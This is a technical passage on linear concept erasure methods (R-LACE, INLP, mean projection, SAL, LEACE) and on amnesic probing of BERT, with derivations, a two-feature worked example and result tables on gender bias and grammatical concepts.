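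R-LACE changed the rest of the space little. The SimLex-999 correlation was 0.399 before R-LACE and 0.392 after. This fits Haghighatkhah and colleagues' explanation that INLP had raised the correlation by deleting many dimensions. Ravfogel and colleagues listed the three nearest neighbours of 15 random words, and only 3 of the 45 neighbours changed. For example, "meals" replaced "cooking" as a neighbour of "dishes".

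A separate experiment applied R-LACE to photographs of faces, where the effect of a projection is visible. Each photograph was shrunk to 50 by 50 grey pixels and treated as a vector of 2,500 numbers. For each of six concepts, including "smile", "beard" and "glasses", removing one direction brought a linear classifier to within one percentage point of chance accuracy. The edit for "glasses" put a dark smear resembling sunglasses on every face instead of removing the glasses. Erasure makes examples with and without the concept look alike to a linear classifier, but the edited examples may resemble one group more than the other.

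### Gender in biographies

In the second comparison, Ravfogel and colleagues compressed BERT's vectors for the biographies dataset to 300 dimensions, then retrained the occupation classifier after each edit. They tested ordinary BERT with frozen weights and a version fine-tuned (trained further) to predict occupations. The table also includes two versions produced by a different method, adversarial training. Always guessing the majority gender gives 53.52% accuracy.

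| Model | Directions removed | Gender accuracy | Occupation accuracy | True-positive-rate gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen | none | 99.32% | 79.14% | 0.145 |
| Frozen | 1, R-LACE | 52.48% | 78.86% | 0.109 |
| Frozen | 1, INLP | 98.98% | 79.09% | 0.137 |
| Frozen | 100, R-LACE | 52.77% | 77.28% | 0.102 |
| Frozen | 100, INLP | 53.21% | 71.94% | 0.099 |
| Fine-tuned | none | 96.89% | 85.12% | 0.123 |
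| Fine-tuned | 1, R-LACE | 54.59% | 85.09% | 0.117 |
| Fine-tuned | 1, INLP | 93.52% | 85.12% | 0.122 |
| Fine-tuned | 100, INLP | 53.04% | 84.98% | 0.113 |
| Adversarially trained, linear adversary | none | 99.23% | 84.92% | 0.124 |
| Adversarially trained, nonlinear adversary | none | 99.57% | 84.87% | 0.128 |

On the frozen model, removing one direction with R-LACE reduced gender accuracy to chance and lowered occupation accuracy by 0.3 percentage points. INLP had to remove about 100 directions and lowered occupation accuracy by 7.2 points. INLP therefore destroyed much more occupation information than was necessary to stop a linear classifier from predicting gender. Anyone who had used INLP to test whether occupation prediction depends on gender would have greatly overestimated the dependence.

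The number of directions does not explain the whole difference, because removing 100 directions with R-LACE lowered performance on occupation prediction by only 1.9 points. This is probably because R-LACE needs just one direction to erase gender, and its adversarial objective then barely constrains the choice of the other 99. In each round, INLP removes a direction that a trained classifier used to predict gender, and such directions may also help to predict occupation. On the fine-tuned model, even 100 rounds of INLP barely lowered performance, perhaps because training on occupations had made occupation information much more prominent in the vectors.

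Erasure reduced bias less than it reduced the accuracy of gender prediction. On the frozen model, removing one R-LACE direction reduced the bias gap by about a quarter, and removing 100 INLP directions reduced it by about a third. Ravfogel and colleagues conclude that the link between how well gender can be predicted and the classifier's bias "is not clear cut".

Newer results suggest that a smaller subspace does not always protect the main task better. In *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations*, Pont and Garth (2026) compared erasure methods by worst-group accuracy, the task accuracy on the combination of task label and concept label where the classifier does worst. They counted only edits that left linear probes with less than 10% leakage, adjusted for chance. On the biographies, R-LACE and INLP both scored about 59.5%. On Waterbirds, a set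 of bird photographs whose backgrounds correlate with species, R-LACE scored 14.6% and INLP 27.9%, compared with 56.5% before erasure. INLP's edit left 6.9% leakage there, so part of its advantage may come from less complete erasure. Still, both methods lost at least half of the original accuracy on Waterbirds, and removing few directions did not prevent this.

### Adversarial training of the whole network

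The adversarial idea is older than R-LACE. *What Happens to a Dataset Transformed by a Projection-based Concept Removal Method?* (2024) describes R-LACE as unifying projection-based and adversarial methods. The usual adversarial approach changes the network itself. For example, Ravfogel and colleagues fine-tuned BERT to predict occupations while a second classifier learned to predict gender from the same vectors. They reversed the sign of the gradient that passed from the gender classifier into BERT, so these updates made gender harder to predict instead of easier.

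By the end of training, the adversary predicted gender with less than 55% accuracy, which researchers commonly take to mean that gender has been removed. Ravfogel and colleagues then trained new probes on the finished network's vectors. These probes predicted gender with 99.23% accuracy when the adversary had been linear and 99.57% when it had one hidden layer, both higher than the 96.89% for the network fine-tuned without an adversary. The gap in true positive rates did not shrink. Ravfogel and colleagues note that Elazar and Goldberg observed a milder version of this failure in 2018.

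The network only had to defeat the one classifier it was trained against, and it could do so by changing how it represented gender faster than that classifier could adapt. The adversary in R-LACE is much more constrained, because the representations stay fixed and a projection can only delete parts of them, not encode gender in a new form. R-LACE also chooses its final projection using newly trained predictors, the same test that showed the adversarially trained networks still encoded gender.

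### The direction that R-LACE finds

In a controlled comparison, Aimoldin, Chen and colleagues (*Detecting a Shift Is Not Enough*, 2026) identified the direction that R-LACE converges to. They simulated two groups of vectors that differed only by a shift along one unknown direction. They gave each method a limited number of paired examples, used it to remove a fixed number of directions, and calculated how much of the squared shift would remain in new data.

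With 32 dimensions, 32 pairs and one direction removed, INLP left 0.687 of the shift. Mean projection, which removes the difference between the two groups' sample averages, left 0.501. R-LACE matched mean projection to four decimal places because the subspace it removed almost completely contained that difference. INLP caught up after four rounds, leaving only about 0.02 more of the shift than the best possible method.

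Even the better methods left half of the shift because 32 pairs were too few to locate its direction accurately. Deleting four directions instead of one lowered the smallest share that any linear edit could leave on average only from 0.49 to 0.44. Using 128 pairs instead of 32 lowered it to 0.20 with a single deletion. A one-direction edit fitted to a small sample can therefore look perfect on that sample and still leave much of the concept in new data. This was much less of a problem in the biographies experiment because it fitted R-LACE to 100,000 examples in 300 dimensions.

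For a concept with two labels, the difference between the class averages points in the same direction as the covariance vector $c$ from the regression game, so R-LACE takes thousands of gradient steps to reach a direction that a single subtraction would give. *LEACE* reports that its closed-form edit, which equalises the class averages, was about 100 times faster than R-LACE on the same biographies and erased gender slightly more completely.

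## How many directions must be removed for exact linear erasure?

For a concept with $k$ labels, removing $k - 1$ directions is always enough, so a concept with two labels needs only one. For squared error, this follows from the regression game in the previous section. *LEACE* proves a more general theorem that covers any number of labels and every convex loss, including the logistic loss that researchers commonly use to train probes.

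### Equal class means

Let the indicators $Z_1, \dots, Z_k$ encode the label, with $Z_j = 1$ for examples with label $j$ and $Z_j = 0$ for all others. Let $\mu$ be the mean of all representations and $\mu_j$ the mean of those with label $j$. A linear predictor maps a representation $h$ to scores $Wh + b$, and a loss $\ell$ compares the scores with the true label. Linear guardedness means that, for every loss convex in the scores, no $W$ and $b$ give a lower average loss than the best constant prediction ($W = 0$).

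According to the theorem, the representations are linearly guarded exactly when all the class means coincide ($\mu_j = \mu$ for every $j$). This is the same as requiring zero covariance between every feature and every indicator, because

$$\mathrm{Cov}(h, Z_j) = \mathbb{E}[hZ_j] - \mathbb{E}[h]\,\mathbb{E}[Z_j] = p_j(\mu_j - \mu),$$

where $p_j$ is the share of examples with label $j$.

The proof that equal means are sufficient uses Jensen's inequality: the average of a convex function is at least as large as the function's value at the average. Within class $j$, this gives

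$$\mathbb{E}\big[\ell(Wh + b,\, j) \mid Z = j\big] \;\ge\; \ell(W\mu_j + b,\, j) \;=\; \ell(W\mu + b,\, j).$$

The right-hand side is the loss of a predictor that gives every example the same scores, $W\mu + b$. Averaging over the classes shows that, when the class means coincide, this constant predictor does at least as well as the original one, whose scores can vary with $h$.

To prove that equal means are also necessary, it is enough to find one convex loss that a predictor can lower whenever the means differ. Cross-entropy, which extends the logistic loss to $k$ labels, is such a loss. The best constant predictor gives each label a probability equal to its share $p_j$. The derivative of cross-entropy with respect to the score for label $j$ is the predicted probability minus $Z_j$, so at $W = 0$ the gradient for the $j$-th row of $W$ is

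$$\mathbb{E}\big[(p_j - Z_j)\,h\big] = -\mathrm{Cov}(h, Z_j).$$

If this covariance is not zero, a small change to $W$ lowers the loss, and the concept is not guarded.

EleutherAI, which developed LEACE, proves that for concepts with two labels, a linear predictor can beat the best constant predictor under the usual classification losses only if its weights have a positive dot product with the difference in class means, $\mu_1 - \mu_0$. The same positive dot product appeared in the regression game, which used squared error.

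### Counting the directions

A linear edit $P$ makes the class means coincide exactly when $P(\mu_j - \mu) = 0$ for every $j$. Its nullspace must therefore contain all $k$ of these vectors. They are not independent, because

$$\sum_{j=1}^{k} p_j(\mu_j - \mu) = \mu - \mu = 0,$$

so each one is a weighted sum of the others, and together they span at most $k - 1$ dimensions. The span can be smaller. If the mean of the neutral words lay halfway between the male and female means, for example, removing one direction would guard all three classes.

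*LEACE* erased 18 part-of-speech tags by removing 17 dimensions, one fewer than the number of tags. By the same rule, Elazar and colleagues would have needed to remove only 11 dimensions for their 12 parts of speech and 40 for their 41 dependency labels, whereas INLP removed 264 and 738.

Mean projection is the most direct way to use this result. Haghighatkhah and colleagues proposed it before the theorem appeared, reasoning that a linear classifier should struggle to tell apart two groups with the same mean. For two labels, it projects out $\mu_1 - \mu_0$. On the GloVe gender words, one projection lowered a linear classifier's accuracy to 50.6%, while INLP needed about 14 rounds to do the same. With neutral words as a third class, removing two mean differences lowered accuracy to 34.2%, where guessing gives 33.3%. Mean projection changed 8 of the 120 nearest neighbours of random words and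 24 of the 66 nearest neighbours of names, while INLP changed 43 and 56.

Spectral attribute removal (SAL), from *Gold Doesn't Always Glitter*, applies a singular value decomposition to the covariance matrix between features and labels. This gives perpendicular directions ordered by how strongly they covary with the labels. If SAL removes every direction with nonzero covariance, it deletes the span of the mean differences and achieves linear guardedness. With two labels, this is identical to mean projection. The original version could remove fewer directions, because it chose how many to remove by comparing the singular values.

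One of SAL's results seems to contradict the theorem. On the GloVe gender words, removing one direction left a linear classifier's accuracy at 100%, and removing a second lowered it to 50.2%. But with two labels, a true covariance matrix has rank one, so there should have been no second direction to remove. This probably happened because the calculation did not subtract the means first. The top direction would then mostly reflect the average of all the embeddings, and the gender difference would come second.

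### Loss and accuracy

The theorem is about loss, whereas *Null It Out* defined guardedness in terms of accuracy. *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications* (Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell, 2022) defines the two separately. Its main definition measures how far the best predictor in a family can reduce cross-entropy below that of a predictor that uses only the label frequencies.

A linear classifier can beat chance on a linearly guarded feature because accuracy is not a convex loss. Accuracy counts every mistake equally, however far the score is from the boundary. Suppose a single feature equals $-1$ for nine tenths of class A and $9$ for the rest, while class B has the same values with the signs reversed. Both classes have mean zero, so the feature is linearly guarded, but a classifier that predicts B whenever the feature is positive is right 90% of the time. Logistic regression would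 not learn this classifier, because using the feature this way raises the loss on the few extreme examples by more than it lowers the loss on the others. The logistic loss is lowest when the feature's weight is zero.

Haghighatkhah and colleagues prove that some high-dimensional datasets remain almost perfectly linearly separable after any single projection. If the smaller class has $m$ points in $d$ dimensions, the best linear classifier may make as few as $m/d$ mistakes, rounded up. For a dataset the size of the one in the GloVe experiment, with 7,500 words per gender and 300 dimensions, that is 25 mistakes in 15,000 words. So no method that removes only one direction can guarantee reducing linear classifiers to chance accuracy on every dataset.

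They also give a method that comes close to the best possible guarantee by replacing each class mean with a Tukey median, a point chosen so that every flat cut through it leaves as many of the class's points as possible on both sides. Unlike a mean, a Tukey median does not move far when a few points are extreme. Projecting out the difference between the two medians forces at least $m/(d+1)$ mistakes, rounded up, which is also 25 for a dataset of this size. Computing Tukey medians in hundreds of dimensions takes too much computation, so they recommend mean projection in practice. The 50.6% accuracy after mean projection on GloVe suggests that extreme points were not a serious problem there.

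He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, point out a similar gap for AUROC, the probability that a score ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. The feature in the example above would rank a random member of B above a random member of A 81% of the time, despite the equal means. A probe that fully minimises a strictly convex loss on the data used for the erasure will still output a constant, so its AUROC there is exactly 0.5. This result follows mathematically from the edit, so it is not evidence about new data, whose class means will differ slightly from those in the sample. Measuring how well the erasure generalises requires a test on held-out examples.

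The count of $k - 1$ also applies only to the dataset as a whole. Men and women can have the same average representation overall while male and female nurses have different averages. To erase gender within each occupation, an edit has to remove one difference per occupation. Haghighatkhah and colleagues removed these differences for the 28 occupations in the biographies dataset. With BERT's vectors, the occupation classifier then had an accuracy of 75.2% and a bias gap of 0.083. Running 300 rounds of INLP instead gave similar accuracy (74.7%) and a smaller gap (0.065).

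### A two-feature example

An example with two features shows how the methods differ. Suppose two equally common classes have means $(1, 0)$ and $(-1, 0)$, so only the first feature differs between them on average. Within each class, the features are normally distributed with variance 1 and covariance 0.8.

The second feature still helps a probe. Within a class, the two features tend to rise and fall together, so a probe can use the second to cancel some of the random variation in the first. The best weights are proportional to $(1, -0.8)$. The score

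$$h_1 - 0.8h_2$$

averages $1$ in one class and $-1$ in the other, with a variance of $1 + 0.64 - 1.28 = 0.36$ within each. The class means are therefore $1/0.6 \approx 1.67$ standard deviations from the boundary, which gives an accuracy of about 95%. Using the first feature alone would give 84%.

INLP projects out $(1, -0.8)$, which leaves each point's component along the perpendicular direction $(0.8, 1)$. The quantity $0.8h_1 + h_2$ has class means of $0.8$ and $-0.8$ and a variance of $0.64 + 1 + 1.28 = 2.92$, so a new probe still has about 68% accuracy. A second round removes this direction too, which sends every point to the origin and erases all other information along with the class.

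Mean projection deletes the first feature and keeps the second, which has the same distribution in both classes, so no classifier can then do better than 50%. Nonlinear classifiers fail too, but only because the two classes differ in nothing except their means. The mean squared change is the average of $h_1^2$, which is 2, the sum of the variance within each class (1) and the squared class mean (1).

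Setting the first feature to zero removes more than necessary, because part of that feature varies with the second feature and is unrelated to the class. An edit can keep that part.

### The smallest edit

Any linear edit that erases the concept must send $(1, 0)$ to zero. Both edited features can therefore depend only on $h_2$, so the result has the form $(ah_2, bh_2)$. Choosing $b = 1$ leaves the second feature unchanged. The change to the first feature is then

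$$\mathbb{E}\big[(h_1 - ah_2)^2\big] = 2 - 1.6a + a^2,$$

which is smallest at $a = 0.8$, where it equals 1.36. This is LEACE's answer. It replaces the first feature with $0.8h_2$, the best linear guess at $h_1$ from $h_2$.

| Edit | Edited vector | New probe's accuracy | Mean squared change |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $(h_1, h_2)$ | 95% | 0 |
| INLP, one round | a multiple of $(0.8, 1)$ | 68% | 0.83 |
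| INLP, two rounds | $(0, 0)$ | 50% | 3 |
| Mean projection | $(0, h_2)$ | 50% | 2 |
| LEACE | $(0.8h_2, h_2)$ | 50% | 1.36 |

In general, LEACE computes the edit in these steps:

1. Subtract the overall mean $\mu$ from each representation.
2. Multiply by $\Sigma^{-1/2}$, where $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the features. This is called whitening, and it makes the features uncorrelated with variance 1.
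3. Apply the orthogonal projection $Q$ that removes the differences between the whitened class means.
4. Multiply by $\Sigma^{1/2}$ to undo the whitening.
5. Add $\mu$ back.

Together they give

$$r(h) = \mu + \Sigma^{1/2}\,Q\,\Sigma^{-1/2}(h - \mu).$$

If some directions never vary in the data, $\Sigma$ has no inverse, and a pseudoinverse takes its place.

Whitening makes it easy to see why this edit is the smallest. Let $u = \Sigma^{-1/2}(h - \mu)$ be the whitened vector. Apart from a constant, each original feature is a weighted sum $s \cdot u$, and an affine edit replaces it with another weighted sum, $a \cdot u$. The new feature has zero covariance with the labels only if $a$ is perpendicular to the whitened mean differences. The mean squared change is

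$$\mathbb{E}\big[(a \cdot u - s \cdot u)^2\big] = \lVert a - s \rVert^2,$$

because the whitened features are uncorrelated and have variance 1. The best $a$ is therefore the allowed vector closest to $s$, which is its orthogonal projection $Qs$. Doing this for every feature gives LEACE's formula.

The same argument works for any weighted sum of the original features. LEACE therefore makes the smallest average squared change to each linear readout of the representation of any affine edit that erases the concept.

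### Why the projection is oblique

The projection is orthogonal in the whitened space but usually oblique in the original space, so points there usually do not move perpendicular to the subspace they land on. In the example, LEACE moves every point horizontally onto the sloping line through $(0.8, 1)$, while mean projection moves it horizontally onto the vertical axis.

The difference is easiest to see in the formula for a single direction. *A Mechanistic Interpretability Study of an Astronomy Foundation Model* (2026) gives this formula for a concept measured by one number, and it also covers concepts with two labels. As in the regression game, $c$ is the covariance between the features and the concept, which for two labels points along the difference in means, and $w = \Sigma^{-1}c$ gives the weights of the best least-squares probe. If the representations have mean zero, the three edits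 are

$$\text{INLP: } h - \frac{w \cdot h}{w \cdot w}\,w, \qquad \text{mean projection: } h - \frac{c \cdot h}{c \cdot c}\,c, \qquad \text{LEACE: } h - \frac{w \cdot h}{w \cdot c}\,c.$$

LEACE moves each point along the difference in class means, $c$, and uses the probe's direction, $w$, to set how far. The best probe is the most accurate linear measure of the concept, so LEACE subtracts less irrelevant variation than mean projection does. Subtracting along $c$ closes the gap between the class means. One round of INLP subtracts along $w$ instead, so it generally leaves some of the gap.

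The points $(1.8, 1)$ and $(-0.2, 1)$ have the same offset from their respective class means. LEACE sends both to $(0.8, 1)$, and mean projection sends both to $(0, 1)$. One round of INLP leaves them well apart, at about $(1.19, 1.49)$ and $(0.41, 0.51)$.

All three edits are identical when $w$ and $c$ point in the same direction. *MidSteer* (2026), a paper on steering generative models by editing their internal vectors, proves a special case of this. If the features are uncorrelated, with mean 0 and variance 1, the standard steering method for deleting a concept is identical to LEACE. Features in real networks are usually correlated, so the choice of edit matters.

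LEACE minimises the average change, but it can move some points further than mean projection does. For example, LEACE moves the point $(0, 1)$ to $(0.8, 1)$, while mean projection leaves it unchanged. LEACE also makes this vector about 28% longer, which an orthogonal projection cannot do.

### When the choice of edit matters

LEACE, mean projection and full SAL all remove the same directions and differ only in where they move the points. Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025) prove in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* that a linear classifier retrained on the edited vectors without regularisation will make the same predictions after any of these edits, provided the loss has a unique minimum. In the example, a new classifier can get the same score from $(0, h_2)$ as from $(0.8h_2, h_2)$ by changing its weight on the second feature.

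A frozen network can't adjust its weights in this way. If a later layer uses the first feature, mean projection always gives it zero, while LEACE gives it an estimate based on the second feature. Amnesic probing keeps the network frozen, so a drop in performance may depend on which edit the researcher used, even when every linear probe for the concept fails equally after either edit.

The smallest average change is not necessarily the least harmful one for a particular task, because LEACE's edit doesn't depend on what the network needs. Holstege and colleagues propose a variant, SPLICE, that erases the concept while keeping the covariance between the features and a chosen task label unchanged. If this covariance is $(1, 1)$ in the two-feature example, LEACE would change it to $(0.8, 1)$. SPLICE keeps it at $(1, 1)$ by replacing the first feature with $h_2$ instead of $0.8h_2$, and the mean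 squared change rises only from 1.36 to 1.40.

If the researcher knows the label of every input, erasure doesn't have to remove any directions. EleutherAI describes a version of LEACE that shifts each class by a constant so that the class means are equal. In the example, it subtracts 1 from the first feature in one class and adds 1 to it in the other. The mean squared change is 1, compared with 1.36 for ordinary LEACE, and both features keep all their variation within each class.

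Because this edit depends on the label, it can leave traces of the label in the edited vectors. In EleutherAI's preliminary experiments, neural networks trained from scratch on these vectors often predicted the concept better than networks trained on the originals. Ordinary LEACE applies the same function to every input, so it cannot add information about the label. EleutherAI therefore recommends the label-dependent version mainly for frozen models, which cannot learn to use the traces.

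## How does erasure test whether a model needs a concept?

Every method so far ends by checking that a newly trained linear probe can no longer predict the concept. Amnesic probing also measures the model's own behaviour. The two measurements support different claims, and evidence for one is easily mistaken for evidence for the other.

### Two meanings of "necessary"

A subspace is necessary for linear readout if no linear probe can predict the concept after the subspace is erased. It is necessary for behaviour if erasing it makes the model worse at its own task.

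An edit can change a model's behaviour without stopping new probes from reading the label, and the reverse can also happen. When a representation contains a label twice and an edit deletes one copy, new probes can still read the other. Jiang points out that the model fails at its task if its later layers use the deleted copy, but behaves as before if they use the remaining one. In small networks that track how deeply brackets are nested, Jiang found that deleting the probe's direction reduced task accuracy by close to a third, although a new probe was as accurate as the original. The reverse happens in BERT, as described below, where linear probes fail but the model predicts words as well as before.

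Philosophers also distinguish between information a system contains and information it uses. *Representation in large language models* (2025) discusses Harding's "use criterion", under which a pattern of activity represents a property only if the system uses the information in that pattern to perform a particular task. Because use depends on the task, a model might need part of speech to fill in a missing word but not to copy a word it can see.

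### What chance accuracy proves

By the class-means theorem, an edit achieves linear guardedness exactly when the subspace it deletes contains the differences between the class means, whatever other directions it contains. *LEACE* calls this "a very weak condition".

If one subspace passes the test, every subspace that contains it passes too. For a concept with two labels, BERT's 768-dimensional space has subspaces of every dimension from 1 to 768 that pass. The largest is the whole space, and deleting it sets every vector to zero.

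If deleting a subspace reduces linear probes to chance, the subspace contains something that every successful linear probe needs, but this doesn't show that every feature in it is necessary. In the two-feature example from the previous section, deleting both features reduced probes to 50% accuracy, and so did deleting only the first. The second feature isn't necessary, because a probe can reach 84% accuracy without it.

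In one version of their BERT experiment, Elazar and colleagues deleted the whole space. INLP removed 820 directions for dependency labels, counting one per label in each round, from a space of 768 dimensions. The model's word-prediction accuracy fell from 57.0% to 4.67%, the same as when they removed 820 random directions. With no information left in the vectors, the model could only give the same prediction every time.

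Deleting more of a representation generally does more harm, so the size of the deletion also affects behavioural results. In *H-Probes* (2026), a study of how language models represent tree structures, deleting the entire representation reduced task accuracy to zero. A drop in performance can show that the model needed something in the deleted subspace, but not that it needed every direction in it.

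A small subspace doesn't show that the model's mechanism is small. *The Confidence Manifold* notes that one direction is always enough for a two-label concept, so success with one direction cannot distinguish a mechanism that uses one dimension from one that uses eight.

Chance accuracy doesn't even guarantee that the class means are equal. In Elazar and colleagues' named-entity data, a probe that always answers "not a name" is right about 86% of the time. A probe with weak information about names might lower its loss by adjusting its probabilities but still answer "not a name" every time. Its accuracy would be exactly at chance even though the class means differed.

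### The steps of amnesic probing

The test applies to any model that the researcher can split into an encoder, which produces the representations, and the layers that follow. It has five steps:

1. Train a linear probe to predict the concept from the representations. If it does no better than chance, there is nothing for a linear method to erase.
2. Run INLP until a new probe scores within one percentage point of chance accuracy on held-out data.
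3. Pass the edited vectors through the remaining layers, keeping their weights frozen, and measure how the model's predictions change.
4. Go back to the original vectors, delete the same number of random directions, and measure the change again. This is the random-direction control.
5. Attach the true label to each edited vector, retrain the layers that follow, and check whether performance returns. This is the gold-label control.

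For step 3, Elazar and colleagues measured the share of words the model predicted correctly and the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between its predicted probabilities before and after the edit. The divergence is zero if the probabilities are identical, and it can reveal changes that leave the model's top answer the same.

The random-direction control tests whether any edit of the same size would harm the model, whatever information it removed. If random deletion lowers performance as much as erasure does, the drop is not evidence that the model uses the concept. In *H-Probes*, deleting a subspace that encodes distances in a tree lowered a 14-billion-parameter model's accuracy on school maths problems by 5.5 percentage points. Deleting a random subspace of the same size lowered it by 2.75 points, so the size of the deletion may account for half of the drop.

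Two edits that delete the same number of directions can remove different amounts of variance, because representations vary much more along some directions than others. A probe's direction may carry far more variance than a random one. Jiang therefore added a control that used only random directions with nearly the same variance as the probe's. Across 32 combinations of model and task, deleting one of these directions never removed more than 0.4% of the model's accuracy above chance. In those experiments, variance alone did not explain the harm from deleting the probe's direction.

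The random control is also less informative when the deletion is very large. In one of Jiang's bracket-tracking transformers, deleting 100 of 128 dimensions with INLP removed 93% of the accuracy above chance, and deleting 100 random dimensions removed 59%. Deleting only 32 dimensions removed 83% with INLP and 4% with random dimensions. The smaller deletion gives much clearer evidence, even though it leaves more of the concept behind.

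The gold-label control tests whether the edit removed something other than the concept. For instance, a word's position in a sentence correlates with its grammatical role, so erasing the role may also erase some information about position. If the model lost only the concept, giving back the true labels should restore its performance. Elazar and colleagues represented each label by a vector of 32 numbers, attached it to the edited representation, and trained these vectors together with an enlarged output layer.

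Retraining the output layer weakens full recovery as evidence, because the layer may learn to work around damage unrelated to the concept. Elazar and colleagues acknowledge that the model may compensate for other losses once it has the labels. A stricter version would also retrain the output layer on the edited vectors without the labels, to measure how much of the recovery comes from retraining alone. Failure to recover is easier to interpret, and suggests that the edit removed information the labels cannot replace.

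Elazar and colleagues argue that Hewitt and Liang's random word tags, which test whether a probe is memorising, are not a suitable control for erasure. A probe can predict those tags only from the identity of each word, so erasing the tags erases information about which word is which. A model needs that information to predict words, so its performance would fall for reasons unrelated to grammar.

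### The results for BERT

Elazar and colleagues erased six concepts from the final layer of the standard BERT model, fitting INLP on 100,000 words for each concept. After that layer, the only remaining step was to score every word in the vocabulary. In the main experiment, the word to be predicted was visible in the input, so the unedited model got about 94% of words right.

| Concept | Probe accuracy (chance) | Directions removed, of 768 | Word accuracy after erasure | Random-direction control | Gold-label control |
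|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency label | 76.00% (11.44%) | 738 | 7.05% | 12.31% | 73.78% |
| Fine part of speech | 89.50% (13.22%) | 585 | 12.31% | 56.47% | 92.68% |
| Coarse part of speech | 92.34% (31.76%) | 264 | 61.92% | 89.65% | 97.26% |
| Named entity | 93.53% (86.09%) | 133 | 83.14% | 92.56% | 96.06% |
| Phrase start | 85.12% (59.25%) | 36 | 94.21% | 93.75% | 96.96% |
| Phrase end | 83.09% (58.51%) | 22 | 94.32% | 93.86% | 96.93% |

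The gold-label scores can exceed 94% because the labels help even an unedited model. Attaching them to the original vectors and retraining raised accuracy by three to four points, so full recovery would be about 97% or 98%.

Coarse part of speech gives the clearest positive result. Erasing it lowered accuracy by 32 percentage points, while deleting as many random directions lowered it by 4.5, and accuracy returned to 97.3% when the true labels were supplied. Erasing named entities lowered accuracy by 11 points, compared with about 1.4 for random directions. For fine parts of speech, the gap between erasure and random deletion is even larger, at 44 points, but random deletion alone lowered accuracy by 38 points.

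The case for dependency labels is much weaker. Random deletion alone reduced the model to 12.3%, so only about 5 points of the 87-point drop are specific to the erased directions. Even with the true labels, the model reached only 73.8%. Elazar and colleagues conclude that dependency information is important for word prediction but acknowledge that the edit must have removed unrelated features too. Because the model barely works after either deletion, it is hard to separate the effect of losing dependency information from that of losing other features.

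The direction counts are also upper limits. The rows of a multi-label probe need not be independent, so a round can remove fewer dimensions than there are labels, and the dependency edit may have left more than 30 dimensions. In *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025) ran a replication with the target word hidden and found that removing a nominal 738 directions lowered the rank of the representations from 760 to 335. Random vectors are almost always independent, so removing 738 of them would remove 738 dimensions. The random-direction control can therefore remove more dimensions than the erasure it is supposed to match.

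### Comparing concepts

In the table, the more directions INLP removed for a concept, the more accuracy the model lost, without exception. Concepts with more labels usually need more directions, so the order of the drops may partly reflect how many labels linguists chose to define. Elazar and colleagues did not control for this, and they decline to rank the concepts by importance.

A further experiment gives a fairer comparison by using 60 rounds of INLP for every edit. It hides the target word, so that BERT has to infer it from context, and erases only the distinction between one part of speech and all the others. BERT's accuracy was 57.0% before any edit. Erasing the distinction between determiners (words such as "the" and "a") and everything else lowered it to 51.0%, compared with 55.8% for nouns and 55.6% for verbs. The random controls all stayed above 56%.

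The model's errors also suggest that it uses part of speech. Elazar and colleagues hid the target word, erased all the coarse parts of speech, and scored each type of word separately.

| Hidden word | Unedited | After erasure | Random-direction control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Determiner | 82.3% | 16.6% | 83.5% |
| Conjunction | 78.0% | 4.3% | 72.9% |
| Particle | 96.4% | 18.7% | 95.7% |
| Noun | 42.9% | 34.3% | 38.9% |
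| Verb | 46.7% | 35.0% | 44.9% |

English has few determiners and conjunctions, so knowing that a gap needs one leaves only a handful of options, while knowing that it needs a noun leaves thousands. After the edit, BERT often put nouns and verbs where small grammatical words belonged, replacing "and" with "rotate" in one case and "of" with "say" in another. Across 12,700 determiners, conjunctions and punctuation marks, an automatic tagger classified 3,982 of BERT's predictions as nouns or verbs, up from 200 before the edit. General damage would probably produce a wider mix of errors, so this pattern is better evidence of a specific loss than the overall drop in accuracy.

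### Does probe accuracy predict importance?

Elazar and colleagues report that a concept's probe accuracy did not correlate with its importance to the model. Across the six concepts, the rank correlation was 0.085 (p = 0.871), where 0 means no relationship and 1 means perfect agreement. They conclude that high probe accuracy does not show that later parts of the network use the information.

That conclusion is right, but the correlation is weak support for it. With only six concepts, a rank correlation must be about 0.89 to meet the usual threshold for statistical significance, so the test could easily miss a strong relationship. The result also depends on how one scores the probes. The named-entity probe has the highest accuracy of the six but beats chance by only 7 points. If one scores the probes by points above chance instead, the figures in the table give a rank correlation of about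 0.77 with the drop in word accuracy. This does not establish a relationship either, since concepts with many labels tend to have both low chance accuracy and large deletions.

The individual cases are more persuasive. A probe identified phrase starts with 85.1% accuracy, 26 points above chance, yet erasing that information did no measurable harm. This suggests that a probe can detect a property the model doesn't need. Ravichander and colleagues had reached the same conclusion by training networks on tasks for which a property was useless and finding that probes could still detect it.

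### What a null result means

Elazar and colleagues interpret their phrase-boundary results as evidence that BERT does not use this information at the final layer. They also infer that the information slightly harms prediction, because accuracy rose by 0.2 to 0.3 percentage points after erasure. A difference that small could easily be noise unless it recurred across repeated runs.

Their main interpretation is reasonable for this layer and task. After the edit, new probes performed at about chance. The KL divergence was only 0.01, so the edit barely changed the probabilities of any words, including those that were not the model's first choice. They describe the component that scores words as linear, so it is unlikely to use information that linear probes miss.

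But when the target word was hidden, erasing phrase starts from the final layer lowered accuracy by 0.8 points and erasing phrase ends lowered it by 1.5, compared with 0.3 and 0.4 for the random controls. These small effects suggest that BERT's output layer may make some use of phrase boundaries when it cannot simply reproduce the word.

The model may also have used the information at an earlier layer and no longer needed it at the end. To test this, Elazar and colleagues erased concepts from each layer in turn and let the rest of BERT run. With the target word hidden, phrase starts mattered most at layers 5 and 7 and phrase ends at layer 6, although the losses were again small. With the word visible, probes could read coarse part of speech with more than 80% accuracy at every layer, but erasing it did the most harm at layer 11, where the model lost 41 points. A null result at an early layer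 is harder to interpret because later layers can recover some of what the edit removed.

Redundant copies can also produce a misleading null result, because the probe may read one copy while the model uses another. In *When Does Syntax Mediate Neural Language Model Performance?*, Tucker, Eisape and colleagues (2022) found evidence of such redundancy in BERT. They split its 768-number vectors in half and estimated how much each half revealed about a word's depth in the sentence's grammatical tree. The estimates were 2.2 nats (a unit of information) for the first half, 2.6 for the second and 2.7 for the whole vector, so each half contained most of the information about depth.

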